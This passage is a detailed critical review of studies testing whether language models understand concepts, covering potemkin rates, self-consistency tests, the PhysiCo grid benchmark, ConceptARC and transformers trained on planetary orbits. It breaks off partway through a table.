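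Misreading the question may have affected scores most in game theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 and GPT-4o scored 0.88, where guessing would score 1. A model that said "yes" to every passage because every passage discusses the concept would also score exactly 1. Yet Claude was right on 79% of the game theory cases in the classification task. Separate error rates for examples and non-examples would help show whether the models misread the question, but Mancoridis and colleagues report only the combined score.

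### Grading answers to exam questions

Their second procedure uses questions and answers instead of examples. It starts from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and has five steps.

1. The model answers an MMLU question. The procedure continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five new questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each of them.
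4. It rewrites each answer to introduce a subtle error.
5. In separate queries, it grades both versions as correct or incorrect.

A grade counts as a potemkin if the model marks one of its ordinary answers "incorrect" or one of its spoiled answers "correct". Mancoridis and colleagues added the spoiled answers so that a model could not do well by marking every answer "correct".

In the paper's illustration, Claude correctly answers that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then writes a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father's grandfather and the other person's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude answers that the two are third cousins, but when it later grades this answer, it wrongly rejects it. The answer is right because the brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers, so the pair share great-great-grandparents.

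Overall, 31% of grades differed from the expected ones, which doubles to the reported potemkin rate of 0.62.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Incoherence | Automated potemkin rate | Unexpected grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | yes | 0.03 | 0.66 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 0.04 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 0.09 | 0.86 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 0.13 | 0.38 | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | no | 0.13 | 0.82 | 41% |
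| o1-mini | yes | 0.16 | 0.66 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 | no | 0.19 | 0.82 | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 0.61 | 0.36 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.64 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Overall | | 0.22 | 0.62 | 31% |

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* halves these figures, as it did the application results. Halving is correct here because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled both columns.

### What the lower bound covers

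Mancoridis and colleagues call the 0.62 a lower bound on the true rate of potemkins. Their argument works for the ordinary answers. If a model marks its own answer "incorrect", it made a mistake either when it answered or when it graded. The procedure also misses some mistakes, because a model can give a wrong answer and then approve it.

The argument that the figure is a lower bound concerns the share of cases that contain a mistake, so it can only apply to the raw figure. Suppose the procedure used only ordinary answers, and a model graded perfectly but got 31% of its own questions wrong. The true share of faulty cases would be 0.31, but the procedure would report 0.62, which is too high to be a lower bound.

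Even the raw 31% is unreliable, because half of the grades concern spoiled answers, which the argument doesn't cover. A model may try to introduce an error but leave the answer right. If it then grades that answer "correct", the grade is accurate but counts as a potemkin. The model has failed to write a wrong answer on request, which isn't obviously a failure to understand the concept. The prompt also required errors to be subtle, so a model may overlook one, just as people who know a subject well miss slips when proofreading.

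The paper doesn't report results for ordinary and spoiled answers separately. A model that rejected 10% of its ordinary answers and accepted 52% of its spoiled ones would average 31%, as would a model that rejected 52% and accepted 10%. The lower bound on mistakes with ordinary answers would be 10% for the first model and 52% for the second.

Two further details weaken the bound for ordinary answers as well. The grading prompt tells the model to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, is completely correct. A model might therefore reject a right answer over a loosely worded step, which wouldn't show that it misunderstands the concept. The models also wrote the questions, and some may be too vague to have one right answer. The result supports the claim that the grade a model gives its own work often doesn't match what it was trying to produce, but it is hard to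 tell how much of that mismatch comes from misunderstanding.

### Why coherent reasoning models did no better

The three reasoning models were far more coherent than the others, with an average incoherence of 0.08 against 0.30. But their automated potemkin rates were almost the same as those of the other models, at 0.61 against 0.62. *Let’s look at another “LLMs lack true understanding” paper* points out this puzzle and asks whether anyone can explain it.

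The simplest explanation is that the two tests require different things. In the incoherence test, the passage often contains its own label, and a model that reasons before answering is more likely to notice the label and work out what the question means. The answers in the MMLU procedure have no such label. The strict grading instruction may also affect reasoning models more, because they examine each answer for longer and so have more chances to find something that isn't completely correct. The test also probably gets harder as models improve, since a stronger model may write harder questions and better-hidden errors, which it then has to find.

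No direct evidence supports any of this, and reasoning can't fully explain the pattern, because Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL also combine low incoherence with very high potemkin rates without producing long reasoning. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.5. With so few models that could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the two tests measure the same weakness.

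### Explain-Query-Test

A few months earlier, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had published a related design in *Explain-Query-Test*. A model explains a concept at length, writes multiple-choice questions and an answer key from the explanation, and later answers the questions without seeing the explanation. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on 20 concepts from each of the 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each concept had five questions, each in four wordings.

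The models did worse on their own questions than on MMLU-Pro, which Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro interpret as a gap between explaining and understanding. The question format could account for some of the difference. The models' questions could have several right options, and the example printed in the paper, on graph theory, has five right options out of ten. With so many possible combinations, a model can know the subject well and still get a question wrong. The answer key also comes from the model, so a low score can mean that the key was wrong.

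The models seem to have given much the same answer across the four wordings, including when it didn't match their own key. They averaged between 0.85 and 0.97 on Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro's stability score, where 1 means the same answer every time. The paper says that four different answers would score 0, but the lowest possible score by its formula is 0.25, still well below the models' averages.

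The abstract describes the results as correlating "strongly" with MMLU-Pro and suggests using the method to rank models without a test set. The correlation is 0.361, so one score accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other, which is too little for ranking models.

### Twelve tests of self-consistency

The largest study of this kind so far is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), by one of the potemkin researchers and a new co-author, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It tested ten models, up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The questions came from five benchmarks, including MMLU and collections of medical and financial questions. For each question, the model first named the concept the question relied on in at most three words, which produced 491 concepts. In each test, the model was then asked to write something with a particular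 property, and judged whether what it wrote had that property. Self-consistency is how often the model judged that it did.

Two of the twelve tests alter a multiple-choice question. In one, the model changes the question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then answers its own version. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which means it picked the intended option about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71.

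The other ten tests end in a yes-or-no question. Four concern an answer and the reasoning behind it, and six concern examples and properties of the concept.

| What the model writes | What it should then agree with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right reasoning | Both are right | 0.66 |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | The reasoning is wrong | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | Both are wrong | 0.79 |
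| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | The reasoning is incomplete | −0.08 |
| An example | It is a valid example | 0.89 |
| A non-example | It is an invalid example | 0.67 |
| An example and its attributes | The example has all of them | 0.78 |
| An example with a false attribute | The example lacks at least one | 0.91 |
| A list of examples | All are valid | 0.60 |
| A list of properties | The concept reliably has them | 0.77 |

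The study has 3,951 scored outcomes, so each model's score on each test is based on about 33. In five reruns of 200 of the cases, an average of 92% of runs matched the majority outcome for their case, so random variation between runs isn't the main problem.

Models agreed with themselves least often on incomplete reasoning, in 46% of cases. One failure in the paper suggests why. GPT-5 had to diagnose a girl's knee pain and give too little reasoning to justify the diagnosis. It named osteochondritis dissecans, a joint disorder, and left out the X-ray finding, but still described her age, injury and the location of the tenderness. GPT-5 then judged the reasoning complete. A doctor might well agree that the description was enough to suggest the diagnosis. If so, GPT-5 judged its answer correctly but had failed to write an incomplete one.

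The low score for lists of examples may also come from the prompt, which illustrates the task by listing rose, sunflower and daisy under the concept "tulip". A model that followed this pattern would list things that aren't examples of the concept, and would then be right to reject the list.

Models sometimes differ greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed in only 39% of cases that its example had all the attributes it had just listed. When it had deliberately included a false attribute, it always agreed that something was wrong. We would expect both results from a model that habitually finds fault with nearly any list of attributes, so the two scores are weak evidence of how well Claude knows the concepts.

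### Consistent models and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more self-consistent models were less reliable. They used medical mistakes from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025), in which language models played both doctor and patient. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the doctor's mistakes and turned each one into a short patient message that might provoke the same mistake again. Proniakin and colleagues kept a message only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake. Medical experts then reviewed 299 of these messages and confirmed 211 distinct mistakes.

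Many of the mistakes are omissions. In one case, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and wonders whether it is anxiety. The model agrees that it sounds like anxiety and lists the symptoms that would call for emergency care, but doesn't treat the chest tightness itself as urgent. The experts checked the mistakes and the messages, but a language model graded the answers. GPT-5.2 avoided the mistake in 53% of cases and Mistral Large in 13%. The cases are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't measure how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use.

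Mancoridis and Hitzig sorted the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as seizures or bleeding risk, and calculated how often each model repeated the mistakes for each concept. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of repeating a mistake change with self-consistency, holding accuracy on a medical exam benchmark constant. The coefficient for self-consistency was 1.116, so an increase of 0.21, the typical spread in self-consistency, would raise a 70% rate of repeated mistakes to about 75%.

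The 440 combinations of model and concept aren't independent evidence, because results from the same model tend to be similar, as do results for the same concept. With standard errors that account for both (two-way clustering), the p-value is 0.036. Ignoring the grouping by model gives a p-value below one in a million, but that smaller value comes almost entirely from counting the same few models many times.

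Even the p-value of 0.036 is probably too low, because it comes from the normal distribution. Gafarov and Ura (2026), in *Refined Cluster Robust Inference*, warn that this approximation can be poor with few clusters, and their simulations show that a better method can matter with as few as ten. The medical analysis appears to have only nine clusters, because Gemini 3 Pro became unavailable during the project and 440 is one short of 49 × 9. A t distribution with eight or nine degrees of freedom, a common small-sample adjustment, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

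The link between consistency and repeated mistakes also disappears within models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig gave each model its own baseline, so that only differences between concepts counted, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). Knowing which medical concepts GPT-5 applies most consistently doesn't help predict where it will repeat mistakes. If consistency were dangerous because models have stable but wrong ideas about particular concepts, we would expect to see the link within models too.

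This null result is not very precise, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.8. The spread of the scores implies that each test contributed one outcome per model and concept, so a model's self-consistency on "seizures" comes from about twelve answers. The noise from so few answers would hide a modest relationship.

The remaining evidence compares nine or ten models that also differ in developer, size, age and style. Such a sample can suggest that two traits go together, but not why, and one unusual model can change the result. Mistral Large repeated more of the mistakes than any other model, yet it averaged only 0.51 on the six general tests about examples and properties, compared with 0.77 for all models. The result also depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236.

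### A tendency to say yes

In all ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" is the consistent answer. Even after writing a non-example, the model is asked whether the text is an *invalid* example. A model that always said "yes" would therefore get a perfect score without applying any concept. The same tendency to agree might lead it to go along with a patient who hopes that chest tightness is only anxiety, in which case self-consistency and medical mistakes would rise together. Mancoridis and Hitzig mention this bias among their limitations.

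The incomplete-reasoning test gives this explanation some support. In this test, a "yes" rates the model's own reasoning as inadequate. A model that can spot missing steps should omit fewer safety warnings. However, the association weakens when this test is removed, which suggests that the models that said yes more often repeated more mistakes. That result is easier to explain if the test partly measures a tendency to say yes than if it measures insight. Alternatively, some models may write shorter, less detailed answers. Such models could easily produce incomplete reasoning on request, and they would omit more warnings from medical advice.

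*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides some evidence against a general tendency to say yes. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two named options and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, all five chose the negative answer more often in the yes-or-no form, by between 31% and 203%. Four of the five, including GPT-4o, also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. But these questions were about other people's texts, and the explanation only requires some models to say yes more readily than others when judging their own work.

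GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the set-up. It was the most incoherent model in 2025, but came close to a perfect score on several of the 2026 tests of examples and properties. For the 2026 tests, Mancoridis and Hitzig told models to write only the example, without saying whether it was valid, which removes the ambiguity in the iterated dominance passage. They also made "yes" the consistent answer to every question. Either change could have raised GPT-4o's score. Reversing half of the questions, so that their consistent answer was "no", would show which one did.

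## Physical concepts in words and in grids

A model that judges poems or games in words may be relying on similar passages in its training text. In *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that help with a benchmark called PhysiCo. It tests whether models that can describe a concept such as gravity in words also recognise it in a small grid of coloured cells. Critics use "stochastic parrot" for a system that repeats words because of correlations, without understanding them. Unlike the potemkin benchmark, PhysiCo includes human scores on the same questions.

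Its design follows summative assessment, a practice from teaching. A teacher who wants to know whether a student understands gravity sets several questions, some easy and some hard, on different aspects such as falling objects and orbits. The teacher then measures understanding by the share of right answers. Yu and colleagues divided their questions into two levels. Low-level questions use words or photographs and require a model to remember or restate a concept. High-level questions use grids and require it to apply or analyse the concept.

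### The tests in words

In one low-level task, the model reads a definition with the concept's name blanked out and picks the concept from four options. A second task uses the same format with 100 photographs instead of definitions. In the third, the model describes a concept and gives examples, and human annotators check the description for errors.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 named the concept from its definition at least 95% of the time, and the annotators found no errors in their descriptions. The people who drew the grids also checked whether these descriptions covered the aspects of each concept that the grids illustrate. GPT-4 covered 90% of those aspects and GPT-3.5 covered 85%. This check is useful because a model that does not connect gravity with orbits would be unlikely to recognise a drawing of an orbit as an illustration of gravity.

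### A falling apple in numbers

The simplest gravity question shows an apple falling from a tree. Below is a small made-up version, with the input grid on the left and the output grid on the right.

```
0 3 3 3 2 0        0 3 3 3 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 0        0 3 3 3 0 0
0 0 5 0 0 0        0 0 5 0 0 0
0 0 5 0 0 0        0 0 5 0 2 0
```

Each digit stands for a colour. The 3s are green leaves, the 5s are a grey trunk, and the 2 is a red apple on a black background. A text-only model gets the digits and a key to the colours, while a model that accepts images gets coloured squares. A real question has three such pairs, and the model chooses which of four physical concepts they illustrate. Guessing scores 25%. Other gravity questions are harder. One illustrates the inverse square law, by which attraction weakens with the square of the distance, and another shows the curved path of a thrown object.

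Five annotators drew 1,200 pairs for 52 concepts from high-school physics, enough for 400 questions. Yu and colleagues call this the Core set and split it into development and test halves, with different concepts in each. They also left out wrong options that could fit the drawing, so "magnet" never appears as an alternative to "gravity".

The 200 questions of the Associative set come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver works out the rule that turns input grids into output grids. The annotators went through 500 puzzles and labelled those that reminded them of a physical concept, so the labels are looser. According to an appendix to *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, a quarter of the labels are "mirror" or "laser", and 15 are "zoom in", which is not really a physical concept.

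### How models and people scored

The table gives accuracy in percent and the date of each model version. The "Low-level" column shows how often the model named a concept from its definition or, for models given images, from a photograph.

| Model | Grid format | Low-level | Core, development | Core, test | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | digits | 97.3 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
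| Mistral 7B (December 2023) | digits | 81.0 | 21.5 | 26.0 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3 8B (April 2024) | digits | 88.5 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | digits | 95.0 | 41.3 | 28.2 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | digits | not tested | 34.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | digits | not tested | 41.5 | 29.5 | 55.0 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | digits | not tested | 46.0 | 46.5 | 42.5 |
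| LLaVA-NeXT 34B (January 2024) | images | 66.7 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| InternVL 1.5 (April 2024) | images | 66.3 | 26.3 | 26.9 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | images | 93.7 | 34.2 | 28.7 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | images | 93.7 | 52.3 | 45.2 | 36.5 |
| o1 (December 2024) | images | not tested | 53.0 | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (December 2024) | images | not tested | 49.8 | 43.2 | 36.8 |
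| People | | not tested | 92.0 | 89.5 | 77.8 |

Three people who had not helped design the benchmark answered each question. They could ask GPT-4o to define an unfamiliar concept, and did so mainly for the test half of Core.

Yu and colleagues report a gap of about 40 percentage points between people and the best models. This holds for the Core set, but DeepSeek-R1 came within 23 points of people on the Associative set. Yu and colleagues explain that DeepSeek-R1 tends to work out an exact rule for each grid, which suits ARC puzzles better than the hand-drawn Core questions. DeepSeek-R1 may also have seen the ARC puzzles before, since they had been public for years.

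Some of the remaining gap on the Associative set may come from the labels. On a subset of the questions, people judged in 10.4% of cases that none of the four options fitted, and they chose the official answer for only a third of these. If the subset is typical, human accuracy on the other questions would be about 83%.

GPT-3.5 was almost perfect with definitions but no better than guessing on the Core test grids, which people found fairly easy. Knowing a concept in words does not guarantee recognising it in a grid. The question is whether GPT-3.5 had trouble with the concepts or with the grid format.

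### Whether the grid format is the obstacle

Yu and colleagues' scores show that the format matters, although they argue that it is not the main problem. GPT-4o answered the same Core questions in both formats, and images raised its accuracy from 34.0% to 52.3% on the development half and from 31.3% to 45.2% on the test half. The effect also varies by concept. GPT-4 with digits scored 43% on the ten buoyancy questions and 80% on the ten inertia questions, while GPT-4o with images scored 100% and 7%, respectively.

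In a direct test of whether it could read the grids, GPT-4o had to identify the objects in 60 pairs, with their colours and shapes, and say what had changed. Annotators judged it right 86.7% of the time, which matches 52 of the 60 pairs. Each question has three pairs, so GPT-4o would read all three correctly about 65% of the time if its errors were independent. If it did as well as people on those questions and guessed on the rest, it would score about 69% on the development half, well above its actual 52.3%. Misread objects could therefore explain a good part of the gap between GPT-4o and people, but probably not all of it.

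Asking GPT-4o to describe the grids before answering didn't help either. It scored 50.7%, which is the best evidence for Yu and colleagues' view, at least for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o wrote the descriptions itself, mistakes included. A cleaner control would have a person write a correct description of each grid without naming the concept, such as "the red cell beside the green block moves straight down to the bottom row". A model that succeeded with the description but failed with the grid would have a problem with the format.

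### Examples in the prompt and fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues also tried to make models more familiar with grids. They put three or nine solved questions about other concepts in GPT-4's prompt, and they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with LoRA on two datasets. One was a synthetic set based on 3,000 grid pairs, with questions about the size of a grid, the positions of the corners of a coloured block, and the transpose (the grid with its rows and columns swapped). The other was ARC itself, which includes the grids in the Associative set but not their concept labels.

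| Model | What was added | Core, development | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | nothing | 41.3 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4 | 3 examples in the prompt | 39.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4 | 9 examples in the prompt | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| Mistral 7B | nothing | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| Mistral 7B | fine-tuning on synthetic grids | 20.9 | 22.5 |
| Mistral 7B | fine-tuning on ARC | 20.9 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | nothing | 23.5 | 21.7 |
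| Llama 3 8B | fine-tuning on synthetic grids | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | fine-tuning on ARC | 22.2 | 22.4 |

The largest gain from fine-tuning was 2.3 points, or about five questions out of 200, and it brought Mistral up to the level of guessing. The results show that a modest amount of grid training is not enough for these two small models, but they leave open what would happen with GPT-4o, or with a small model that had learned to read grids. Yu and colleagues therefore go much too far when they conclude that the failures come from "intrinsic deficiencies" in the models.

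There is good reason to doubt that Llama 3 and Mistral had learned to read grids. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, asked the same models, before any fine-tuning, where the corners of a coloured block were. Llama 3 was right 4% of the time and Mistral never, while GPT-4o was right 91% of the time. Fine-tuning on separate ARC puzzles raised Llama 3's score on 100 test puzzles only from 5% to 9%, and Mistral's from 2% to 3%. If similar training in the PhysiCo study left the models almost as bad at grids as before, their unchanged scores are very weak evidence about their grasp of gravity. Yu and colleagues don't report how well the models in the PhysiCo study could read a grid after fine-tuning.

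The two papers share five authors, yet Wu and colleagues name unfamiliar input formats as one of the three main limitations they found. When they replaced the digits with coordinates described in words, GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring how one block moves and moving another the same way rose from 13% to 53%. Its accuracy at filling in an enclosed area fell from 96% to 72%, so words are not always better. But a model can evidently locate a block in a grid of digits and still have trouble using that information.

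Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on Core questions with their correct answers, then tested it on 80 Associative questions with overlapping concepts. This tests transfer to new items drawn in a different style. Accuracy fell from 22.1% to 20.9%, a difference of one question. GPT-4 and GPT-4o instead got nine labelled Core examples in the prompt, and each lost about three points, or two to three questions. Yu and colleagues attribute the drops to superficial correlations in the examples. They may be right, but differences this small on 80 questions could easily be chance. Core also has only 400 questions for 52 concepts, so Llama 3 had little to learn from.

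More targeted training can teach a small model to manipulate grids. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on six basic operations, and its accuracy rose from 39% to 98% at changing colours and from 2% to 27% at mirroring. Its score on full ARC puzzles, which combine such operations, fell from 5% to 2%. They see this as a failure to combine skills, but weak individual skills may be enough to explain it. After training on moving and copying blocks, Llama 3 got 26% of the moves right, 27% of the copies and 5% of the puzzles that needed both. Two independent steps with success rates of 26% and 27% would both succeed about 7% of the time.

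### Seeing the grid and finding the rule

Results on other grid puzzles are further evidence that perception matters. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had models describe each image separately, so that the descriptions could not reveal the rule, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. GPT-4o's accuracy on Mini-ARC, a simplified version of ARC, rose from 8% to 20%. On another test, the weak model LLaVA-1.5 improved from 22.0% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's, so most of its trouble had been with seeing the objects.

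Wang and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures to perception. That figure may be somewhat high, because they classified each failure by its earliest mistake. If a model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, the failure counts only as a perception error. GPT-4o also still failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles when given the descriptions.

A model can also find the right concept and then fail to produce the grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside". Models had to state the rule as well as produce the output grid. Given the puzzles as images, along with programming tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% of them but produced the right grid for only 5.8%. PhysiCo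 avoids this problem because models only have to name the concept.

Digits caused the opposite problem, because they can serve as surface cues. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size and then by the digit representing their colour, and removed the first two. This fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Such rules sometimes produce correct grids. About 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people, although about a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

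### Models from 2026

Nobody appears to have published PhysiCo scores for models from 2026, so the gap of about 40 points applies to models up to January 2025. It has probably narrowed, since models have become much better at closely related puzzles. In 2025, o3 solved 77.1% of the ConceptARC puzzles when given them as digits, while people working from images solved 73.0%. With images and no tools, o3 solved 5.6%, so any estimate of the remaining gap would again depend on whether models receive digits or images.

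*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. The researchers made 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts and gave them to models as digits. Each puzzle has three example pairs and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from 2026, got 63.5% of the test grids right, while the slightly larger Qwen3-32B from 2025 got 10.5%. Qwen3.5-27B's scores varied by concept, with 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid and 33% on counting. It solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, so it often finds something that works for some grids without reliably applying the full rule. The researchers did not test the strongest closed models of 2026, which may do considerably better.

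They also tested the effect of more training data by training a small vision model with 18 million parameters from scratch. With three example pairs per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24, it got 77.4%, more than any of the language models. So when a model fails after training on a few examples, the shortage of examples can be largely responsible. The gain applies to new grids that follow a rule the model has already trained on. Because the model learns a separate code for each puzzle, the experiment doesn't test whether it could apply the same concept under a new rule.

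## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

The PhysiCo researchers fine-tuned models to try to improve them, but fine-tuning can also test what a model has already learned. If a model has learned a law, a little training on a new quantity that depends on the law should be enough for it to get new cases right. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to a model that predicts the orbits of planets. The model is a transformer, like most language models, but they trained it only on simulated orbits, so its results don't directly show what a chatbot understands about gravity.

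Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later found a law of force that explains the ellipses and also applies to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues test whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has learned anything like Newton's law.

### The inductive bias probe

Many rules fit any small dataset. A learning algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to use some of these rules over others when generalizing to new cases. Vafa and colleagues reason that if a model has learned the state of a system, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next, it should tend to use rules that depend only on that state.

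In the simplest example, a piece moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The model sees only a list of moves, and the state is the piece's current position. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe has five steps.

1. Train a model to predict the next move.
2. Assign 0 or 1 at random to each position.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples with these labels.
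4. Have the copy label new sequences.
5. Repeat with other random assignments, 100 in all, using a fresh copy each time.

Write φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) for a copy's label. The probe then measures two probabilities over all the copies:

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(y), given φ(x) = φ(y))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(y), given φ(x) ≠ φ(y))

A model that gives every sequence the same label scores perfectly on the first measure and fails the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The probe measures consistency rather than accuracy, because a position missing from the 100 examples could have either label.

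The transformer always predicted a legal next move, but it scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

### Ten million solar systems

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, ignoring the planets' pull on each other. Each sequence lists the bodies' x and y coordinates at regular intervals of either one week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

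The model predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The transformer did much worse on the probe. The state here consists of positions, velocities and masses, so Vafa and colleagues used 100 small datasets in which the output was a linear function of these numbers. For comparison, they fitted an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

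They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict force. Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them. For the planets of our own solar system, the researchers supplied the correct size and direction of the force at 1% of the points on each orbit, and the transformer had to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, while an oracle did well with the same number of examples.

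A larger experiment used 10,000 systems and only the size of the force. The transformer trained on 9,000 of the systems, plus two points from each of the 1,000 test systems. Vafa and colleagues then ran a symbolic regression on 1,000 of the predictions, searching for a short formula that fit them. They did this five times with different random samples, which they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
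|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁·m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

With the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

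The table shows that the transformer's predictions follow no simple law, which is already a failure, but it doesn't show that the transformer has five laws. A formula search always returns a formula, even when none fits. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If m₁ is in solar masses, the Galaxy 2 formula is constant to within a few parts per million, and the formulas for Galaxies 3 and 4 change so rapidly with m₁ that they look like fits to noise.

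The oracle also had an unfair advantage because it received each planet's mass directly. The transformer could hardly work out the mass from the positions, since the stars are at least 500 times heavier than their planets and a planet's mass barely affects its orbit. But this probably doesn't explain the failure. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which made the masses irrelevant. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the formula for its predictions was m₁/exp(r), which at least falls with distance but isn't Newton's law.

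### Neighbouring positions and ellipses

The oracle in the force experiments also predicts forces without using Newton's law. For each new point, it averages the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states, which works because the force changes smoothly along an orbit. The transformer may therefore have failed for a more basic reason than not learning the law of gravity, such as representing poorly which positions are close together.

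In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network initially has no information about which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues tried to use a linear formula to recover each bin's coordinate from its numbers in the model that Vafa and colleagues had released. The fit had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds.

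Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on coordinates without bins, adding some noise to stop errors from building up. These models still didn't favour Newton's law as long as they were given many past positions. The table shows approximately how well the researchers could read two kinds of quantity from the network's internal values.

| Positions the transformer can see | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
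|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Last 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

A transformer given 100 past positions of a planet can fit an ellipse to them and extend it. Two positions are too few for this, so a transformer given only two has to work out how the planet is accelerating. The transformers given more positions predicted orbits more accurately.

A model can predict orbits accurately without representing the law of gravity. When each planet is pulled only by its star, every orbit is an exact ellipse, so a model can predict the planet's path by continuing the ellipse, without computing a force. More data of the same kind wouldn't change that, but data where the ellipse and the law give different predictions might, such as the orbits of planets that noticeably pull on each other.

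The "Keplerian" and "Newtonian" transformers differ less than their names imply, since the weaker quantity is still readable at about 0.9 in both. Gravity also had the same strength in all these simulations, so the force depended on position alone. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their Newtonian transformer would pass it.

### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

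Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to the test itself in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that the orbit model had encoded the force and that fine-tuning destroyed the encoding. To support this, they repeated the experiment and compared full fine-tuning with a linear readout, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a simple formula on its internal values. They tested both on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range.

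| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
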